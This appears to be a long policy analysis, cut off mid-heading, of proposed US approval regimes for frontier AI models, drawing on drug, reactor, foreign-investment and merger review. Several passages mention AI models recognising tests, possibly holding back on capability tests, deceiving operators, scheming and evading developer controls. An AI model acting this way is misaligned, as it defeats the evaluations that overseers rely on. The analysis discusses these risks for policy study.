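Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five black box warnings, said the FDA had missed many itself, and released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports corrected rates of 15 percent for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent for 226 others, which reduced the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. After the correction, only 28 percent of the drugs were in the near-deadline group, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's remark unless the two sides were measuring the deadlines differently.

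In a 2012 study, Carpenter and a different team tested whether the deadlines caused the bunching, using a longer record of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a still-unapproved drug in each month of review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and by month eight the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the deadlines themselves affected the timing of FDA decisions.

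The safety results come from a smaller sample of 337 drugs. Compared with the rest, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that time pressure cut short the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, the harm comes more from approving acceptable drugs with inadequate warnings than from approving bad ones.

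The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed these findings in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. In their own regressions, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also co-written the FDA's published reply to the 2008 study, so the paper was partly the agency's defense of its own record, though that doesn't invalidate the criticism.

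A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, later found a smaller effect in an overlapping period. Their 2017 paper covered all 222 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 (katheride reproduces the abstract in *Hot Topics*, for a medical college library). Products approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the rate of later safety events. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

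The most likely alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and therefore reach the deadline more often. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found that reviews longer than 400 days were associated with earlier safety actions after approval, which also fits this explanation. The long reviews probably didn't make those drugs dangerous. The 2012 study adjusted for a drug's novelty, disease and priority status, but could not adjust for how worried the reviewers were.

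Removing a formal deadline might not stop regulators from rushing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December and at the end of each month, though none had a formal year-end quota. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects. They couldn't tell whether the rush did net harm, because a regulator that is normally too cautious might help patients by hurrying. One remedy they suggest is to hold some drugs approved in busy periods for another look before final clearance.

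These studies suggest that decisions in an AI review would very likely bunch near the deadline and could plausibly be careless. It is harder to predict whether the errors would be wrongful clearances or wrongful refusals. The 2012 study looked only at approved drugs, partly because an FDA rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company. An AI office could also refuse a model to get rid of the work. But S. 5616 would require the office to justify a refusal and not a clearance, so an overworked official would find clearance easier.

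### Reactor licensing

Reactor reviews take much longer, but Congress and the White House have both tried to shorten them. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 25 months after accepting an application to make a final decision on a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, for a familiar design at an existing nuclear site. The staff must finish its safety and environmental reviews within the first 18 months, leaving seven for hearings and the decision.

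President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, went further by telling the Commission to write rules that allow at most 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor of any type, and one year for a decision on keeping an existing reactor running. The order also gave the Commission 18 months to issue the final rules, a period that ended in November 2026. The rules are supposed to enforce the decision deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the Commission can collect from applicants.

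A fee cap gives the Commission a reason to finish on time, but if a review is late because the Commission has too few engineers, losing the fees could make the shortage worse. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about cutting the budget of an agency that Congress considers too slow.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was speeding up its reviews before the new rules were due. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation for TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application, rather than the 27 months originally scheduled. The Commission approved construction in March 2026, but TerraPower needs a separate license to operate the plant.

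Supporters of the deadlines argue that the Commission has spent too much effort on remote risks and ignored the harm from not building reactors, including continued pollution from fossil fuels. They also see little reason to examine a familiar design from scratch at every site. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, argued that the ADVANCE Act would weaken safety oversight in the name of efficiency. The Kemmerer review doesn't show whether faster reviews weaken safety, because the reactor hasn't run yet and serious accidents are too rare to compare fast reviews with slow ones. An AI office trying to prevent catastrophes would have a similar problem.

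The argument about familiar designs applies only partly to AI. A reviewer could reasonably spend less time on a minor update to a model it had already examined. But developers seek approval for new frontier models because those models can do things the old ones couldn't, so the reviewer could reuse less of its earlier work than an engineer reviewing the same reactor design at a different site.

### Foreign-investment review and the option to refile

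S. 5616 borrows some of its wording from the statute for CFIUS, the interagency committee on foreign investment. That statute gives the committee 45 days to review a deal, "beginning on the date of the acceptance of written notice", and S. 5616 uses the same phrase for its 90-day period. If CFIUS still has concerns after its review, it can open an investigation lasting another 45 days, which can be extended by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

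The bill leaves out several provisions that make this procedure work:

- CFIUS must comment on a notice or accept it within ten business days if the parties stipulate that it has jurisdiction. Congress added this rule in 2018. S. 5616 has no equivalent.
- CFIUS can suspend a deal that may threaten national security while it reviews it. The AI office would have no express power to pause a launch.
- A cleared deal is normally safe from later government action unless the parties misled the committee. S. 5616 offers cleared developers no such protection.

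CFIUS often needs more time than the statute allows. The parties then commonly ask to withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the first 45-day period if the committee agrees. The extra time lets the parties and the committee negotiate conditions, such as restrictions on who can see sensitive data, so that the committee isn't forced to recommend blocking the deal.

According to CFIUS's annual reports, companies filed 286 full notices in 2022 and withdrew and refiled 68 of them, or 24 percent. In 2023, they refiled 43 of 233, or 18 percent. Many parties refile because they are close to an agreement. Refiling also has political uses, as in September 2024, when CFIUS let Nippon Steel refile its notice for the purchase of U.S. Steel, which moved the decision past the presidential election.

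The same thing could easily happen under S. 5616. Suppose that on day 80 the office finds that a model's safeguards against bioweapons questions are weak but fixable. The developer could wait for a refusal and request a re-review, or it could withdraw its notice, fix the safeguards and submit a new one. Withdrawing would avoid a formal prohibition, and the office would get another 90 days after accepting the new notice. The bill doesn't address withdrawal, but if the office allowed it, a 90-day review could take 180 days without anyone missing a deadline.

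A withdrawal isn't necessarily a bad outcome. An office that has found a fixable problem should have time to check the fix, and it would be unreasonable to refuse a model only because the deadline had passed. But the office might press developers to withdraw whenever it is behind, to give itself more time. S. 5616 would require an annual report on the number and outcomes of the office's reviews (§4(g)(4)), but not on withdrawals. Congress could require the office to report those too, and to count the total wait from the first notice.

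#### What happens when a merger deadline expires

Merger review, by contrast, lets a deal proceed if the agencies do not act in time. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. In the terms used for the AI bills, this is a standstill followed by a default in the applicant's favor.

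The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents and data, a step known as a second request, but they do this for only around 2 percent of reported deals. The waiting period then normally lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, so they can shorten it by answering quickly. The buyer can also restart the initial period once, without a new fee, by withdrawing its filing and refiling within two business days. This gives the agencies another 30 days and may avoid a second request.

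Letting the deadline expire doesn't amount to approval, and the agencies can still sue to undo a completed merger. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission began warning some companies that its investigation was still open and that they would be closing their deals at their own risk. But the deadline gives companies a date on which they may lawfully go ahead, and it gives the agencies a strong reason to act before then.

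A similar rule for AI would make developers wait 90 days and then let them release the model unless the office had objected. It would be clearer than S. 5616 and would keep a backlog from halting releases. It would also make understaffing more dangerous, since any model the office failed to review in time could be released. Courts can sometimes break up a merged company, though slowly and with difficulty, but they can't retrieve the weights of an open-weight model. A sensible compromise would be to let developers go ahead after 90 days without a decision if they keep the model on their own servers, and to require a decision before they publish weights.

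### Money and staff for the AI reviewers

Agencies with experienced reviewers still miss some deadlines, and recent drug reviews show how hard it is to measure the effect of losing staff. The FDA met or exceeded all ten of its review performance goals in fiscal 2024 and, according to preliminary data, eight of ten in fiscal 2025, a period of heavy staff losses. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) cites an RBC Capital Markets analysis in which missed deadlines rose from an average of 4 percent to 11 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The analysts cited staffing as one of several strains.

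Results for the whole year looked better. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) cites an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers met nearly all their commitments. That analysis leaves out drugs the FDA turned down or hadn't decided on. In the RBC data, formal letters declining approval rose to 15 percent in the same quarter. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but an agency can also meet its deadlines by sending more applications back.

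A new AI office would be in a weaker position than the FDA because it would have to recruit its reviewers while writing the rules. S. 5616 would help the office compete with AI companies for specialists by exempting 50 posts from the usual civil service hiring and pay rules, and the office could hire more staff under the normal rules. Eight named agencies would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more (§4(d)(2)), and the staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

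The bill authorizes $50 million but doesn't appropriate it, so the office would get nothing until Congress did. If the full amount arrived every year and five developers sent the office 37 notices a year, it would have about $1.35 million per notice. Some of that would have to go to its other duties, which include writing red-teaming standards, tracking large data centers and setting customer-identification rules for sellers of advanced chips. The FDA's fee for one new-drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, so the full $50 million equals fewer than eleven of those fees.

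With fifty specialists and eight borrowed officials, the office would have about six people for each of the nine or ten reviews open at once, if none of them had other work. That might be enough to check a developer's test results against a rubric, but it seems too few to repeat difficult tests independently for every model. A single developer's safety team could be larger than the whole office.

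The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would charge permit applicants fees, so its agency's income could grow with the number of applications, much as the FDA's does. But the agency would need more people. If the same 37 models each required separate panels for the weights permit and the deployment permit, the agency would decide 74 applications a year. At 60 days each, about 12 three-member panels would be sitting at any time, or 36 officials, not counting technical evaluators or the panels for hardware and training.

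Fees could also make a regulator too friendly to the companies that pay it. Congress can reduce this risk by making fees payable whatever the decision, as drug application fees generally are. Developers might also gain influence over the review goals. The drug industry negotiates review goals with the FDA every five years, and a handful of AI companies might do the same with an AI agency. The best safeguard would be for Congress to set the goals itself and publish how often the agency met them.

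S. 2938 authorizes no money. The Department of Energy already has national laboratories with powerful computers and secure facilities, but it would have to pay for the testing program out of other funds or wait for a separate appropriation. Because the bill sets no deadline for completing tests, a staff shortage would lengthen waits without showing up in statistics on missed deadlines.

Congress could expose reviewer shortages at little cost by having an AI office report its vacancies alongside the number and age of its open reviews. The FDA committed to publishing quarterly progress toward its hiring goals, and does so on its page *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. Reporting wouldn't add reviewers, but it would help Congress tell whether the office was slow because it was cautious or because it lacked staff.

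### Where the comparison fails

The drug findings don't apply directly to AI review because the review periods differ so much in length. The 2012 study counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the last two months before the deadline. In a 60-day AI review, every on-time decision would fall in that window, and in a 90-day review only the first month would fall outside it. The findings therefore don't show that clearing a model in week 12 would make a serious problem 6.92 times as likely.

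A shorter deadline might do more damage because officials would have less time to investigate unexpected findings, or less damage if they only had to check a few well-defined tests. A better study of AI deadlines would compare models with similar risks under different review periods. There may never be enough frontier models for that, since even the drug researchers, who had hundreds of products to study, were left arguing over a handful of warnings.

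Drug reviewers also start with much better evidence than AI reviewers would. A company typically spends five to ten years on human trials before applying, and the FDA has long experience in judging the results. AI tests are newer and less settled. More time helps only if the reviewer has a useful test to run, so an extra month might help a reviewer catch a poorly run cyber evaluation but do little about a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

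Drug regulators can correct some of their mistakes later by adding a warning or withdrawing the product. The AI office could perhaps do the same for a model on a company's servers, which supports a fairly short review followed by close monitoring. If the weights are published, the office can stop the model from spreading only during the review before release, so giving both kinds of release the same 90 days makes little sense.

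## What the reviewer must decide

Extra time helps a reviewer only if the law makes clear what would justify a refusal. Under S. 5616, the government could stop a model if its developer hadn't done enough about five kinds of danger. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would instead require the developer to earn a permit by scoring well on a longer list of criteria. S. 2938 covers the widest range of harms but wouldn't let officials refuse a model even if they found all of them.

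### S. 5616: "insufficiently mitigated" risks

The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write most of the standard and then apply it:

1. Set a baseline risk, a measure of how far someone could get toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with no help from any frontier model that the bill covers (§5(c)(1)(C)).
2. Design an evaluation of whether a model's outputs raise those risks above the baseline. The office can't require developers to use it to test for other kinds of risk (§5(c)(1)(B), (D)).
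3. Write standardized rubrics, or fixed scoring guides, for judging whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs (§5(c)(1)(E)).
4. In each review, apply the rubrics to the developer's test results and determine whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks (§5(d)(2)).

The Under Secretary may then prohibit deployment if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of these five kinds (§5(e)(1)(A)). The bill doesn't define sufficient mitigation or specify how much added risk is too much, so the rubrics would have to do both. The Under Secretary must send the rubrics to Congress within a year of enactment (§4(g)(3)), but Congress wouldn't have to approve them.

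Measuring against a baseline is sensible, since a model that only repeats a textbook doesn't make an attack much easier. But the bill refers only to "a person", so the office could make the same model look alarming or harmless by choosing different test subjects. A model might triple an untrained volunteer's chance of completing a dangerous lab procedure and make no difference to a virologist who could already do it.

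The baseline also excludes help from any other covered frontier model, including those already on sale. Suppose three such models already give a novice the same help with a pathogen. A fourth would add very little to the real danger, but all of its help would count as added risk. This puts latecomers at a disadvantage, but if the baseline included existing frontier models, each risky release would make the next one easier to approve.

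Models below the compute threshold count toward the baseline, so it would rise as they improved. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an AI risk advocacy group, proposed a comparison with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines and textbooks. Those baselines would rise much more slowly.

Oddly, the final standard doesn't include the baseline. The baseline governs how the evaluation is designed, while the rubrics and the power to prohibit concern risks and safeguards in general. A developer could argue that a model that adds nothing to the baseline has no risk to mitigate. A reasonable official would probably agree, but the wording doesn't require it.

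The limit to five risks keeps the office from becoming a general AI regulator, but it also leaves out most loss-of-control problems. A model that attacked outside systems on its own would presumably count as a cyber risk, but the baseline measures what a person can do, so the evaluation is better suited to a human attacker using a model than to a model acting alone. If officials found that a model deceived its operators in ways unrelated to the five risks, they could describe the problem in a study for Congress (§4(f)) but couldn't prohibit the model because of it.

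The review also does not weigh a model's benefits, whereas the FRONTIER Act weighs anticipated benefits against catastrophic risk. A model's potential to speed up vaccine research would not formally count in its favor. Because the Under Secretary "may" prohibit a model but does not have to, the Under Secretary could allow a valuable one despite its risks, but a developer couldn't insist on this.

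The office must also check that the developer has complied with the rest of the act, including its cybersecurity standards (§5(d)(2)(C)), but breaking those rules isn't a ground for prohibition. A company with careless security could be fined and still release its model, unless the office treated the risk of theft as insufficiently mitigated.

### S. 2938: a list of harms and no pass mark

Under S. 2938, testers at the Department of Energy would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" (§5(b)(1)). These include loss of control, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and attempts at any of the listed harms. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" (§3(2)). Read literally, the "and" would require erosion of all three, though the drafters surely meant any of them.

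Some of these definitions are very broad. Loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" (§3(12)(A)), whether or not anyone is harmed. A chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator asked for 100 would qualify. No model could pass a test that used this definition. The definition is less of a problem in a data-gathering program, because testers can record trivial and serious failures separately, but a simple count of incidents would be useless.

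Testers can't observe harm to labor markets before a model's release. They could measure how well the model does an accountant's tasks, but whether accountants then lose work depends on the model's price, how many firms adopt it and what their clients will accept.

The report that developers get at the end of testing (§5(b)(4)) has no pass mark, and the Secretary can't refuse a model because of it. The program must also develop recommended containment protocols and mitigation strategies (§5(b)(5)), but developers don't have to adopt them. If a result were alarming, the department could warn the developer and Congress. The department must also draw up options, including "potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise (§5(b)(8)), but the bill wouldn't let it carry them out.

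### The 2024 model bill: scoring the developer as well as the model

The permit system in the Center for AI Policy's model bill applies to "high-concern" systems. According to Mowshowitz, these are systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, and any system at or very near the frontier. The new agency would write rules for scoring applications and decide what it takes to win approval (§8(e)). For a deployment permit, it would consider (§8(j)):

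- evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions
- plans for tracing the system
- plans to prevent access to it in places without adequate AI safety laws
- plans to stop later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from adding risk
- plans to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary
- the danger that it could advance AI capabilities or survive and spread on its own
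- direct catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and hacking

The agency would also score the applicant's plans for insurance and incident reporting, its record of forecasting what its models can do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its promises (§8(f)). Applicants for a training permit would have to predict how the model's capabilities will develop and explain what they would do if the prediction failed, including stopping the run (§8(i)).

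The bill lists these factors without assigning weights or a passing score. Mowshowitz disliked the idea of granting a permit for meeting seven criteria out of ten and wanted clear safety requirements instead. Under a points system, a company with excellent insurance and a detailed incident plan might also outscore a rival whose model was much less dangerous. The agency could prevent this by requiring a minimum score on the most important factors. It could also require precautions such as outside audits, penetration testing and limits on computing use, and would have to explain omitting any precaution the bill lists (§8(e)(2)–(3)).

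The agency would have 12 months from enactment to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to write stricter deployment requirements for them (§9), so the category could exist for 18 months without its own release rules. The agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proofs of alignment and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought today's methods couldn't meet these conditions, so the rules would work as a ban until better methods existed.

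### Who has to prove what

S. 5616 puts the formal burden on the Under Secretary to determine that a model's risks are insufficiently mitigated, rather than on the developer to prove that the model is safe. But the bill sets no standard of proof, and the developer supplies most of the evidence, so the office could conclude from a thin submission alone that the safeguards are inadequate.

Under the model bill, the applicant has to persuade the panel, which can withhold the permit if it remains in doubt. Writing in Reason about a separate bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, Chilson complained that developers would have to "prove a negative to a hostile regulator". The complaint fits the model bill's top tier well, because no amount of testing can show that a system is inherently unable to help build a weapon. It is less fair as a criticism of the ordinary permits,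 which depend largely on evidence and plans that a developer could produce.

According to Deccan Chronicle, senators were debating a "duty of care" in September 2026 that would require developers to prove only that they were taking reasonable steps. It is easier for a company to show that it tested a model, fixed the flaws it found and guarded the weights than to show that the model is safe. If failing to prove reasonable steps were enough to trigger the blocking power that Stan describes, the government could stop a release without establishing that the model was dangerous.

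Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. According to CNA, the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Even with these numerical thresholds, a judge would have to decide what makes a risk imminent when nobody has yet used the model.

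Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would not require approval, so it avoids the question of proof. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release (§3(c)). A board of officials and outside experts would decide which capabilities pose a serious risk. That decision would help determine which models are covered, not whether they may be released. After testing, the agency would share security guidance that developers would not have to follow.

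### One model under three standards

Suppose a developer recruits 300 volunteers with no laboratory training and divides them into three equal groups. Each volunteer tries to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. With the internet and older AI tools, 25 of 100 succeed. With the new model stripped of its safeguards, 45 succeed. With the version customers would get, which refuses most dangerous requests, 27 succeed.

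Under S. 5616, the developer would report a rise of 20 percentage points over the baseline for the bare model and two points for the finished product. The office's decision would then depend on whether a persistent user could get past the model's refusals, whether customers could retrain it, and whether the company would notice such attempts. If the safeguards held up on these points, the office would have little basis for a prohibition. If a consultant had defeated them in an afternoon, the office could prohibit deployment, and the developer could fix them and request a re-review.

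Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy could ask for the model's weights, remove the safeguards itself and have expert attackers test the finished version. It would probably record a weaponization risk, although the definition of that term covers foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government, and does not clearly include a lone amateur. The developer would get a report that might describe the 20-point rise in detail. If the developer had supplied everything the department wanted, it could launch the next day without changing anything.

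Under the model bill, the 20-point rise would probably be enough to make the system high-concern. A panel would count the biological risk against the system and the monitoring and shutdown plans in its favor, then consider the company's record. The panel could grant the permit, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse. Two companies with identical models and test results could get different decisions because one had a better reputation.

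### Favoritism and newcomers

Mowshowitz, who supports licensing in principle, thought the reputation factor was a serious flaw because following the rules wouldn't entitle a developer to a permit. Officials could refuse a company that had annoyed them, and he suggested that the clause might be a first step toward denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. In Reason, Chilson argued more broadly that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits, and that because it would be funded by fees and fines, it would have an incentive to impose them.

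There are decent reasons to consider an applicant's record. A shutdown plan does little good if the company won't carry it out, and a company that has hidden incidents before might hide them again. The Atomic Energy Act likewise lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider an applicant's character, along with its technical and financial qualifications. But a new company has no record. The agency could treat a missing record as neutral and count only proven misconduct against an applicant, which would keep most of the benefit of considering records without favoring incumbents just because they are older.

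The model bill has its own protections against favoritism. Senior officials couldn't own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years (§4(b)), and choosing panel members at random would make it harder to steer an application toward a friendly reviewer. But random panels may be inconsistent, so outcomes could depend partly on luck. The bill also provides fee exemptions for research and support for small businesses (§8(d)(6)). In his reply to Chilson, Green-Lowe emphasized that the bill targets only the most advanced and dangerous systems. That would spare most small companies, but not a startup trying to build a frontier model.

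S. 5616 doesn't make reputation a factor, and its fixed rubrics leave less room for favoritism once a review begins. But an office free to choose which models to review could still single out a company it disliked. Published rules for selecting models would help. The bill says new requirements should "not bar new entrants" (§2(b)(2)), but only as a nonbinding sense of Congress. More usefully, the National Institute of Standards and Technology may offer developers technical assistance (§6(a)), which could help a startup that has no biosecurity team.

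Events in 2026 have made the fear of political retaliation harder to dismiss. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's nominally voluntary review framework amounts to a licensing regime, and that its use of export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatens every future frontier model. The use of those controls is a good reason to worry about giving officials more power, but it also shows that they can pressure a developer without a licensing law. A statute with written criteria and a duty to explain refusals might leave them less freedom than they have now.

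Defenders also point out that without public standards, the companies make these decisions. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that companies can't be trusted to write the rules for their own products. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluation.

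Fixed standards would reduce officials' discretion. Under Senator Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write risk-based standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before release. An auditor with a checklist has less room to punish an unpopular company. But Mowshowitz objects that determined companies will satisfy the wording of purely technical rules and ignore their purpose, so achieving the same safety requires stricter rules for everyone. He found no fully satisfactory solution to this problem, and there probably isn't one.

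### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't trace every copy, control who uses the model, stop people from modifying it or shut it down. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment in the model bill and concluded that an open-weight model would fail five of them, including alignment, since users could train the good behavior away. He thought a serious reading of the criteria would make high-concern open-weight models illegal. He objected more to the drafters' reluctance to admit this than to the result itself.

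The bill is meant to avoid an outright ban on open models. It requires the agency to consider both the difficulty of recalling a dangerous open model and the benefits of transparent, collaborative development, and it forbids automatic decisions (§8(k)). But no panel could find that a published model had a working recall plan. The panel would have to excuse the lack of a plan or find that the model didn't need one, in which case the model arguably shouldn't have been in the high-concern tier.

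Chilson claimed in Reason that open-source projects would have to verify all their users' identities and ensure that each user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, saying that open projects would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to apply safety rules fairly to open approaches. He is right that the bill wouldn't burden every open project, since low-concern systems face no restrictions. But his answer misses the problem for developers of high-concern models, because a fee exemption doesn't help them trace or shut down copies on other people's computers.

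S. 5616 has no recall criterion, but open models would have difficulty passing its safeguards test. In the example above, the hosted model added two points of risk and the model without safeguards added 20. If users could strip the safeguards from published weights, the office should judge an open release by something close to the larger figure. The usual arguments for open weights, such as outside scrutiny and competition with the biggest companies, wouldn't formally count, because the review doesn't weigh benefits.

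An open-weight developer's best route under S. 5616 would be to leave dangerous abilities out of the model, for example by filtering sensitive biology from the training data, so that removing the model's refusals would expose much less. The bill seems to anticipate this, since its red-teaming standards cover "data curation and processing" (§5(b)(2)(B)) and its evaluation can cover the types of data used in training. Filtering wouldn't stop a user from giving the model the missing papers, and it would be harder for cyber risks, because finding a software flaw and fixing it take largely the same skills.

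### Whether tests can support a yes or a no

A reviewer must decide whether to approve a release, but test results rarely give a clear yes or no. The three-group trial above would be large by the standards of the field, and it would still leave a reviewer unsure. The safeguarded model raised the success rate from 25 to 27 percent. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a 10-point fall to a 14-point rise and doesn't prove that the safeguards worked. The developer would need about 590 people in each group to narrow the margin to five points.

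Even a precise result would measure only a capability, not the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends modeling the whole path from capability to harm, but it accepts that some numerical estimates would have "unacceptably large error bars". For risks that can't be estimated well, it recommends working through scenarios systematically instead. A reviewer can justify a refusal with a scenario, though scenarios are easier to dispute than numbers.

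Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for relying on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits that depend on methods nobody has developed. The same objection applies to S. 5616, which would give a new office one year to design an evaluation for five kinds of risk.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well frontier models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but this ability weakens any evidence that the model is robustly aligned, because its good behavior might not continue after the test.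 This matters less for capability tests in which experts retrain the model to perform as well as it can, although a model could conceivably hold back there too.

Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cyber evaluations, meaning that its scores had reached the top of the scale. A reviewer could learn from such a result that a model can do the hardest tasks in the test, but not how much more it can do. S. 5616 neither requires the office to update its evaluation nor prevents it from doing so. The model bill calls for updating the rubrics as needed, and S. 2938 requires tests that match or exceed expected real-world attacks, so the department would have to keep improving its tests.

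Defenders of approval can fairly reply that weak tests are also a poor basis for releasing a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories drew this conclusion from the summer's incidents and called for more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment. A reviewer can also rely on evidence other than test scores, such as how quickly a developer fixes a broken safeguard or whether it restricts answers to dangerous biology questions to verified researchers.

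Developers already make decisions without conclusive tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. An official might not be able to act on the same evidence under S. 5616, because the bill requires the official to determine that the model "poses" insufficiently mitigated risks. If Congress wanted the office to be equally cautious, it could let the Under Secretary require stronger safeguards when tests didn't rule out a serious risk, and reserve prohibition for developers that refused.

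## Refusal, re-review, appeal and penalties

Once the review office refuses a model under S. 5616, delay starts to hurt the developer, who can't launch the model until an official or a court lifts the prohibition.

### Re-review and appeal under S. 5616

The Under Secretary must explain every prohibition and may add technical feedback (§5(e)(2)). The developer can then ask the same office for a re-review, which the office must prioritize and finish within 90 days of receiving the request (§§5(d)(5)(B), 5(e)(3)). The developer can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior, who has 90 days to "confirm or change" the decision (§5(e)(4)). A re-review makes sense for a developer that has repaired its model, and an appeal for one that thinks the office was wrong.

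The table follows a developer that files each request on the first possible day, while the officials use all the time they have.

| Day | Appeal straight away | Re-review first, then appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Office accepts the developer's notice | Office accepts the developer's notice |
| 90 | Office finishes its review | Office finishes its review |
| 95 | Developer learns of the refusal and appeals | Developer learns of the refusal and requests a re-review |
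| 185 | Secretary decides | Office finishes the re-review |
| 190 | | Developer learns of the second refusal and appeals |
| 280 | | Secretary decides |

These figures exclude any wait for the office to accept the notice. The table is also based on the assumptions that the Secretary's 90 days run from the developer's request, which the bill doesn't specify, and that an appeal process already exists. The Under Secretary has to set up that process, and would therefore write the rules for appealing their own refusals.

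Filing on the same day is optimistic. The office has five days to report a refusal but no deadline for explaining it, so a developer could learn of the refusal on day 95 without being told the reason. For a re-review, it would also have to submit whatever materials the Under Secretary considered appropriate. If repairing and retesting the safeguards took six weeks, the longer route would end around day 322.

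At the 2026 median of one release every 49 days, a leading developer would finish five more models in 280 days and might well abandon the old one. An appeal could still be worthwhile, because the office would presumably judge the newer models by the same rubrics, and the Secretary could correct a misreading of those rubrics.

The value of a re-review depends partly on how much the office reveals about the failure. A developer that learns only that its biological safeguards are inadequate can't tell what to fix. But if the office shares the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards, the developer can block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The office could avoid both problems by describing the type of failure in detail and keeping some test prompts secret for the re-review.

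S. 5616 does not stop a developer from requesting a re-review and an appeal at the same time, which would bring both decisions by day 190. The decisions might conflict, since the Secretary could confirm the prohibition just before the office cleared a repaired version. The bill also sets no limit on the number of re-reviews, so a developer could request another one every 95 days. Because re-reviews take priority, repeated requests could delay the first reviews of competitors' models.

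A developer might also avoid both routes by retraining the model slightly, renaming it, running the evaluation, sending a new notice and launching the next day, because the bill has no test for when a modified model becomes a new one. The government would then have to argue that the two were the same model. Congress could prevent this by extending each prohibition to any later version that still has the same risk.

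On appeal, the Secretary may change a refusal as they consider appropriate, and the bill does not require them to apply the rubrics or give reasons. A well-connected company could therefore win an appeal on grounds other than safety.

### Taking a refusal to court

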